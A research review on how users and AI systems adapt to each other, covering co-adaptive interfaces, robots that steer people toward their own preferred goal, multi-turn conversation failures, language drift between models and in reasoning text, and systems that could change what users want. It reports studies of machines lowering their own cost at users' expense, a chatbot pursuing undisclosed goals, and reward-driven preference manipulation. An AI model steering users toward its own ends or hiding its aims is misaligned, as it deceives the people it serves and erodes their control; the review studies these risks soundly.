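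In the simulations in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, the user and interface converged fastest when the interface adapted as quickly as the user. Users of every learning speed also converged sooner with an adaptive interface than with a fixed one. Frequent complete changes seem to be the main thing to avoid. The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that fully retraining a decoder every day disrupts the user's learning, while occasional adaptation produces signs of skill similar to those with a fixed decoder.

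Madduri also varied a penalty on the decoder's "effort", roughly the size of its settings. This changed how much effort users put in but not how accurately they followed the target. Pairs of users and decoders can therefore be equally successful while dividing the work differently, and the designer influences the division. Measuring success alone wouldn't reveal that one assistant needs much more careful prompts from its users than another. The researchers have since published this work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Gillam, 2026, *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*).

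Longer training of both sides has also worked outside the laboratory. In *The Cybathlon BCI race*, Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018) trained two people with severe spinal cord injuries to control a character in a racing game with their brain activity. The researchers credit the participants' competition results to mutual learning, but two people are too few to show how much each side's learning contributed.

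A faster machine can also help the person. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023), 20 people moved a mouse or finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their action and on a hidden action by a machine, which was adjusting to reduce a different quantity. The researchers tested seven adjustment speeds. At the slowest, the person and machine ended near a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing alone, and at the fastest they ended near a different point that was better for the person. A machine that reacts almost instantly follows a predictable rule, so the person can find the action that brings out the best reaction.

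This probably doesn't contradict Madduri's result. The fast machine in the bar game always reacted to a given action in the same way, so people's task stayed the same. The fast muscle decoder kept changing what a given movement did, and people had to control many muscle signals instead of a single value. A user can likewise benefit from an assistant that adapts quickly if she can predict how it will adapt.

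### Whose goal the pair reaches

Understanding the user benefits a model only in the sense that its training or instructions favour outputs that suit her. If they favour something else, the user and model can settle on a way of communicating that suits the system.

Chasnov and colleagues demonstrated this with another 20 people. The machine tried slightly different rules for reacting to the person, measured which lowered its own cost, and adjusted its rule in that direction. Over ten rounds, its cost fell to a level not significantly different from the lowest possible, while the person's cost rose. People still responded about as well as they could to the bar they saw, and the machine didn't need to work out what they wanted. A company that tests small changes to an assistant and keeps those that raise its usage could unintentionally steer users in much the same way.

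Robots have also guided people towards a goal they did not choose. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, had 51 people use a joystick to direct a robot arm that was clearing two bottles off a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted the robot to take first, and the researchers then programmed the robot to treat the other one as better. This represented cases where the robot has information the person lacks, such as that one bottle is too heavy.

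The robot assumed that a person who notices it heading for a different bottle from theirs will switch to that bottle with probability *α*, which the researchers call adaptability. It estimated *α* and the person's current goal from the joystick input, and lowered its estimate of *α* if the person kept resisting. The robot received 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the worse one, and lost 0.32 points for each step of clear disagreement. It could therefore hold out for the better bottle for about three steps of disagreement before it would do better to give in.

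The penalty was necessary because only the robot could move the arm, so a robot designed only to complete the task could completely ignore the person using the joystick. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), by contrast, a person and a robot carry a table together and have to turn it the same way, so a robot that ignores a stubborn partner makes no progress. A chat assistant is in the same position as the robot controlling the arm, since it alone writes the answer.

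Everyone did the task three times with one of three robots:

| Robot | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the person and tries to guide them | 16 | 9 took the robot's preferred bottle on the last trial, and 12 did so at least once |
| Only follows the person's preference | 17 | 2 changed bottles at some point |
| Always takes its preferred bottle | 18 | The robot took its preferred bottle every time |

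Only one of the people who changed bottles with the first robot gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. People trusted this robot more than the one that ignored them. Their ratings averaged 3.94 out of 5, not significantly different from those for the robot that simply followed instructions, though a moderate difference could go undetected in groups of this size.

An earlier experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues with the table task had 69 participants, according to *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025). *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern there and in other settings. Teams performed better with mutual adaptation than with a robot that only adapted to the person, and trust was similar.

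"Performance" here means reaching the goal the robot treats as better. The person benefits from giving way if the robot is right about the heavy bottle, but if it is wrong, the same method would lead her to give up a good choice, and she would trust the robot just as much. The experiment couldn't distinguish these cases because the researchers decided which bottle was better and always picked the one the person hadn't chosen.

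People can spend weeks adapting to a chatbot without knowing its goals. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for a month with a chatbot called Day, which had a goal for each conversation that the researchers revealed only in later interviews. Some participants felt pushed when Day kept asking for more about their feelings. Learning about its strategies gave some participants a sense of control and spoiled the experience for others. The study examined who seemed to be in charge of the conversation, not whether Day understood people correctly.

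### How often researchers have studied both sides

Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works on people and AI systems working together and recorded who adapted to whom.

| Direction of adaptation | Works |
|---|---|
| Nobody adapts (a single interaction) | 23 |
| Only the person adapts | 12 |
| Only the AI adapts | 8 |
| Both adapt to each other | 7 |

Only 11 of the 50 studies followed people beyond a single interaction. Studies of one interaction can't show whether the mutual adaptation between a user and a model settles, or whether it settles on something good for the user.

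The seven works on mutual adaptation include a theoretical account of how people and AI might change each other across whole populations, a catalogue of patterns in how people and robots learn together, and a system that helps groups find statements their members can agree on, so not all seven are experiments on conventions between a user and a chat assistant. Moghaddam and Alipour chose the 50 works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, so 7 in 50 isn't an estimate of how common such research is overall. But they selected from 124 candidates and required a link to adaptive collaboration, which should have made studies of mutual adaptation easier to find than in the field at large.

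They recommend tests that follow the same partners over repeated episodes and compare each result with what the person or the AI could do alone. These tests would also need groups in which only one side can adapt, as in the bottle experiment, to show what adaptation by the other side adds.

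## How mutual adaptation drifts into miscommunication

A user and a model that adapt to each other can end up understanding each other less well. Drift is a change in usage or interpretation that makes messages reflect the user's intent less accurately, whether or not either side notices. To an outsider, it can look like a useful private convention. In Zeng and colleagues' basket game, one human pair used descriptions like "the one we worked hard on last time". A newcomer wouldn't know which basket that meant, but a partner who remembered the last round would.

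### Three tests for drift

| Test | What the researcher does | Sign of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded goal | Writes down what the user wants before she sees any output, then compares the outputs with it | Outputs match the goal less well as the pair adapts |
| Fresh partner | Gives the same information to a partner who has no history with the user | The newcomer does better than the original partner |
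| Restatement | Asks the user to spell out what she thinks the model understood | Her account differs from what the model does |

In the fresh-partner test, the result is a sign of drift only if the newcomer does better, because the pair's history must then be hindering them. Newcomers can do worse even when the pair's private conventions are good. The restatement test can reveal that the user wrongly believes the model shares her understanding, for example that "the Monday note" is for her team only. It can't detect a change in what she wants, since she will sincerely describe her new aim. The recorded-goal test detects that change but can't show whether it was a good one.

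In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained two neural networks together, a speaker and a listener, on a reference game with two cartoon scenes. In one round the speaker produced "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. The listener still picked the right scene, but a person could only guess.

The pair passes the recorded-goal test if the goal is for the listener to find the target. A human newcomer does worse than the trained listener, as with any private convention. The restatement test doesn't apply because there is no user to ask. The researchers can only guess what the message meant to the pair. It may have meant that Mike's hat was yellow or that the target picture was darker.

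Whether the speaker has drifted depends on whom its messages are for. If the networks only had to communicate with each other, "Mike has a hat" would be a private convention that works. But the researchers wanted a speaker that people could understand well enough to find the picture, and by that standard it has drifted.

### Presumed agreement

When a conversation continues, people usually take it as a sign that what they said was accepted. A chatbot almost always continues the conversation, so its users can easily assume an understanding that doesn't exist.

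*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbot logs from WildChat and Bing Chat with conversations in which a person played the assistant. A language model labelled each turn, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of three human annotators.

| Share of that party's turns | With a chatbot | With a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
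| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects the assistant or rewords a failed request | 23% | 7% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasise that chatbots clarify a third as often as their users do. But the human assistants in their study also clarified in only 2% of turns, so a low rate isn't necessarily a problem. Chatbots and human assistants differed more in how often users had to fix a misunderstanding. That comparison is rough, though, because the human assistants were helping with set tasks, which are probably less ambiguous than ordinary requests to a chatbot.

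Users who had just corrected the model or reworded a message were more likely to do so again. In WildChat, 12% of users' messages at the start of a conversation were corrections or rewordings, compared with 30% of messages that came right after one. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. One failure may lead to another, but some conversations may simply be harder throughout. For example, if users corrected the model in 40% of messages in a fifth of conversations, and in 5% of messages in the rest, the overall rate would be 12%, but the rate right after a correction would be 28%, even though no correction caused another.

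The researchers also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from about 1,700 opening requests in WildChat, only some of which needed a question from the assistant. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always answered directly, which was right for the clear requests, but they asked a suitable question in only about 2% of those that needed one. A small Llama model scored 54% overall when a separate predictor told it when to ask, compared with an average of 23% for the unaided models. However, the researchers had used the same kind of predictor to choose the benchmark's requests, which may have favoured this method. The score also measures whether a model asks, not whether its eventual answer improves. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies answering after a clarification as the remaining bottleneck.

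M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tested one remedy for miscommunication, which was to train an assistant to ask clarifying questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details from the assistant, and had a language model play a user who knew them all. The assistant questioned this simulated user, wrote its own description, and was rewarded for the share of hidden details it recovered. Training raised that share from 28% to 78%. Without questions, the assistant recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

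Seventy-six people then tried to recreate reference photographs with an image generator, using the trained assistant for half of them and the untrained one for the rest. With the trained assistant, people answered fewer questions, an average of 2.8 instead of 4.9, and produced images closer to the photographs. They also finished sooner, in 440 seconds instead of 534, though they read and wrote more words because the questions were longer. The trained assistant had no significant advantage when people answered one question or none, which suggests that its advantage came from the answers. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so the study doesn't show how well such questions work for people still deciding what they want.

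### Early wrong guesses

When a model answers before it has all the information, that answer can also skew its later ones. Suppose a user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The model answers three hours. The user then mentions that two melt every 15 minutes, which makes the right answer five hours, but the model's earlier answer is still in its input.

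In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message to each of 15 models. The models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the complete instruction. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95% of their performance with the complete instructions, so splitting the instructions had removed little information.

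The models could often still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Their scores in the best tenth of attempts fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues think this happened because the models answered too early, relied too much on those answers, attended too little to the middle of the conversation, and wrote long replies that introduced new assumptions. Two messages were enough to cause the problem in the two models they tested for this.

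Newer models still do worse in multi-turn conversations than when they get complete instructions at the start. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on four of the six tasks, and the model's average score fell from 91% to 48.5%. (The paper gives the first figure as 92.7%, but its four task scores average 91%.) *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used all six tasks and found smaller losses, from 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o lost 19 points in the same test, so the newer Luna is only somewhat more robust. Grok 4.5 scored highest with complete instructions but lost 16 points, more than Luna. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that the loss also persists when models can retrieve documents.

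These users are all simulated, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues point out that they don't object when the model guesses wrong. Real users often do, so the experiments may exaggerate the loss. Laban and colleagues expect simulation to understate it, because their simulated users always provide all the necessary information in the end. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions. In that study, GPT-5's score fell from 75 out of 100 on the first question to 59 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58 to 50. Follow-up questions may be harder for other reasons, so the conversation may not be the only cause of the drop.

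Li and colleagues tested whether the models' earlier replies caused the failures. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of the failed conversations succeeded, but 15% of the successful ones failed. Some of these reversals would have happened on any rerun, but in a smaller comparison with reruns that left the history unchanged, removing the replies still raised scores considerably. The average gain across all tasks was only about 3 points, because the replies sometimes contained useful work. Removing them helped with calls to other software but hurt coding.

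Restating the user's requirements also helps. With GPT-4o, Laban and colleagues found an average score of 59% when information arrived in pieces, 65% when each message repeated everything so far, 77% when a final message restated it all, and 93% with a complete instruction at the start. Liu, Zhu and colleagues had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6%. The rewriting model worked from the same conversation, so much of the necessary information must have been there, although Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that models fail because users leave information out. One rule the rewriting model learned was to collect details only from the user's messages, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that earlier replies can mislead.

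A user can apply the fresh-partner test herself by putting all her requirements into one message in a new chat. If the new answer is better, the old conversation was probably making the answers worse. Answers vary, so she should try more than once. She should also keep any useful work from the old chat, such as code that already runs.

### Training on wording that suited an earlier model

Don-Yehiya and colleagues worry that if developers train the next model on Midjourney prompts full of "magic words", it will learn the wording that works best on Midjourney instead of what people want and how they naturally say it.

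The same could happen with summaries. Suppose 100 people ask for a "short summary". Sixty want two sentences and 40 want three paragraphs, but the model always gives three paragraphs. Of the 60, 45 learn to write "two sentences" instead. That leaves 55 people who still ask for a "short summary", and 40 of them, or 73%, want three paragraphs. Because most of the people who wanted something shorter have stopped using the phrase, a developer who trains on these conversations would keep that length, although it is wrong for 60% of newcomers.

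Nobody appears to have measured this harm, so it remains an inference. A developer could measure it by training one version of a model on experienced users' messages and another on newcomers' first requests, with the newcomers' goals recorded in advance. A new group of people, whose goals are also recorded, would then try both versions. If the version trained on newcomers' requests served them better, the developer could give newcomers' requests more weight in training. Discarding experienced users' wording altogether would be a mistake, because those users would have to relearn how to ask.

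### Language drift between models

Models can drift further from ordinary language when their training rewards only success at a task. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) describes how researchers usually train communicating agents, first on human language and then on completing a task together. The agents drift in the second stage because they can succeed with any code they both understand.

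Lazaridou and colleagues measured this drift by replacing the trained listener with people. The table shows how often the trained listener and the people picked the right one of two similar scenes.

| How the speaker learned | Listener trained with it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Task success only, without any English | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Human captions, then task success | 82% | 62% |
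| The same, with a penalty for departing from its original English | 79% | 69% |
| Human captions, then choosing the most useful of 20 captions | 83% | 86% |

The networks that started without English invented a nearly perfect code that people couldn't understand at all. A speaker trained first on captions and then rewarded for success got better at communicating with its partner but worse at communicating with people. The most successful method kept the caption writer unchanged and trained only the choice among its captions, so it produced ordinary English and learned which sentence would help.

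The researchers distinguish three types of drift. In structural drift, the grammar breaks down, as in "it is camping camping". In semantic drift, words change meaning, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the sentence is good English and true of the picture, but the partner takes it to mean something a person would not, as with "Mike has a hat". To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers limited a speaker to captions that people had written. As they let training change more of the two networks, the trained listener's success rose from 88% to 96%, while people's fell from 92% to 88%. The fall is small, but it suggests that checking whether messages are fluent and true isn't enough to ensure that people understand them.

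Researchers have also tried to keep the meaning of messages stable by tying it to something outside the pair. Lazaridou and colleagues used a listener that was trained on human captions and couldn't adapt to the speaker. This raised people's success with the penalised speaker from 69% to 75%, but barely changed the best speaker's results. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied two translation networks that communicated through an intermediate language. Their messages drifted dramatically when training rewarded only the final translation. The proposed remedy is to link the messages to pictures so that they keep their meaning.

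*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests agents' vocabulary directly. Agents apply terms to the same events, and the method certifies the terms they rarely disagree on. The agents then use only certified terms and repeat the test to detect drift. This reduced disagreement by 51% in fine-tuned language models. But two agents can agree on a term and still understand it differently from the user, so a person would have to take the same test to show that the terms keep their ordinary meaning.

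In these experiments, models adapted to each other, but the people who tested the models did not adapt. A user who speaks ordinary English and complains when she doesn't understand would probably limit such drift in a chat assistant.

The language of current reasoning models may drift even without a partner to adapt to. These models write out steps before answering, and much of their training rewards only the correctness of the final answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example of "Claudish", a nickname for the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means only owners can merge. The paper proves that training on a fixed set of example texts limits how far a model's language can move from human language, while rewarding only the answer does not.

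They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn. Their measure of drift, averaged over prompts, is:

drift = Σ P(text | human) × ln(P(text | human) ÷ P(text | model))

The sum is over all possible texts, each including both the reasoning and the answer, so this measure also counts greater accuracy as drift. Suppose there are only two possible texts, both in plain English, and people write the correct one 60% of the time. A model that writes the correct one 99% of the time has a drift of about 1.2, and at 99.99% its drift is about 3.0, though it has invented no new language. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can be entirely in the answers, but they still count it as drift. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that readable reasoning must reduce performance.

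DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed languages, provides better evidence for a trade-off. Sullivan and Koller note that penalizing this mixing made the model's text more readable but lowered its performance. Developers could check whether such a penalty is worthwhile by measuring both accuracy and how well new human readers understand the text.

### Users who change their aims

A user may also stop wanting what the model can't provide. Suppose she wants essays in her own voice but keeps getting polished, generic ones. She might give up on that aim or come to prefer the generic style. Either way, she complains less, and the conversation looks more successful.

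*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) formally describes this. Its model gives the user a family of reward functions R_*θ*, rather than the single fixed function in standard models of decision-making. Here *θ* stands for the user's current preferences, which the system's actions can change. The same output can therefore be good by one set of the user's preferences and bad by another.

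| | Value by her original preferences | Value after months of generic essays |
|---|---|---|
| Essay in her own voice | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Generic essay | 0.4 | 0.9 |

In this invented example, a system that maximises her eventual satisfaction would keep writing generic essays until she liked them. A system that always followed her original preferences would avoid that, but it would also ignore anything she had learned about good writing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment and find that each may allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

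The framework shows that a system could have an incentive to change what people want, but it doesn't show that chat assistants do this. The observations offer less direct evidence. M R and colleagues cite research in which writers sometimes revised their own work to fit a machine's suggestions. Copilot users brought it fewer kinds of task over time, perhaps because they gave up on some, though they may also have learned where it was most useful. The flattering GPT-4o update raises the same concern, but without data on whether anyone's preferences changed.

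A possible remedy is to save the user's aim before her first request and later show it to her next to the outputs she has accepted. She can then decide whether she changed her mind for a good reason. To test whether the model caused the change, researchers could record people's aims, randomly give them either outputs that fit those aims or the model's usual outputs, and later let everyone choose between the two kinds. If the people given the usual outputs had moved further towards them than the others had, that would be evidence that the model influenced them. The users' own verdicts after seeing both kinds would help show whether the influence was harmful.

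### Unequal burden

Some users have to adapt much more than others to get the same result. In a 2021 diary study by Mengesha and colleagues, African American users of voice technology described changing how they spoke so that it would recognize their speech. Recognition errors also made them feel that the technology was not designed for them. A diary study can show what this adaptation is like, but it can't measure how much more these users adapt than other people do.

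A system's final success rate can hide how often some users have to repeat themselves. Suppose a voice assistant understands 90% of attempts by speakers of one dialect and 65% by speakers of another, and everyone tries up to three times. The assistant eventually understands 99.9% of requests from the first group and 95.7% from the second. But the second group needs 47 repeat attempts per 100 requests, compared with 11 for the first. A log of completed requests would also leave out people who give up early. Some people who played Zeng and colleagues' basket game with GPT-5.2 stopped asking it questions once they seemed to realise that asking didn't help.

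Retraining could make the inequality worse if the developer keeps only the recordings that the system recognized. Those recordings would contain more speech that people had altered for the machine and less of their ordinary speech. This is an inference from how the data would accumulate, not a result of the diary study.

The obvious remedy is to train the recogniser on more ordinary speech from the people it understands poorly. To test this remedy, a developer could give speakers of different dialects the same recorded goals and ask them to speak as they would to a friend. The developer should then compare how often the first attempt succeeds, how often speakers repeat themselves and how many give up. If only final success improved, speakers might just have become better at adapting to the system.

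### Chatbot vocabulary in human speech

People may also pick up a chatbot's words and use them with each other. Beccia and Massaro, in *Co-Adaptation in an Ecosystem of Human–Machine Dyadic Interaction*, describe a 2025 *Washington Post* article reporting that words ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", were becoming more common in human speech. They treat this as a sign of co-adaptation, but their evidence is second-hand, and the study they cite is, according to its title, about why ChatGPT itself overuses "delve". Even if people are using the word more, some may have picked it up from other people rather than from a chatbot.

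Even if chatbots did spread the word "delve", that alone wouldn't be miscommunication. If a colleague says she will "delve into" the sales figures and everyone expects her to examine them closely, they have understood her. Miscommunication would arise if the meaning drifted, so that some people used "delve" for a quick look while others still expected a thorough one. Researchers could test for this by asking speakers what they meant and listeners what they understood, since counting how often people use the word doesn't show how they interpret it.
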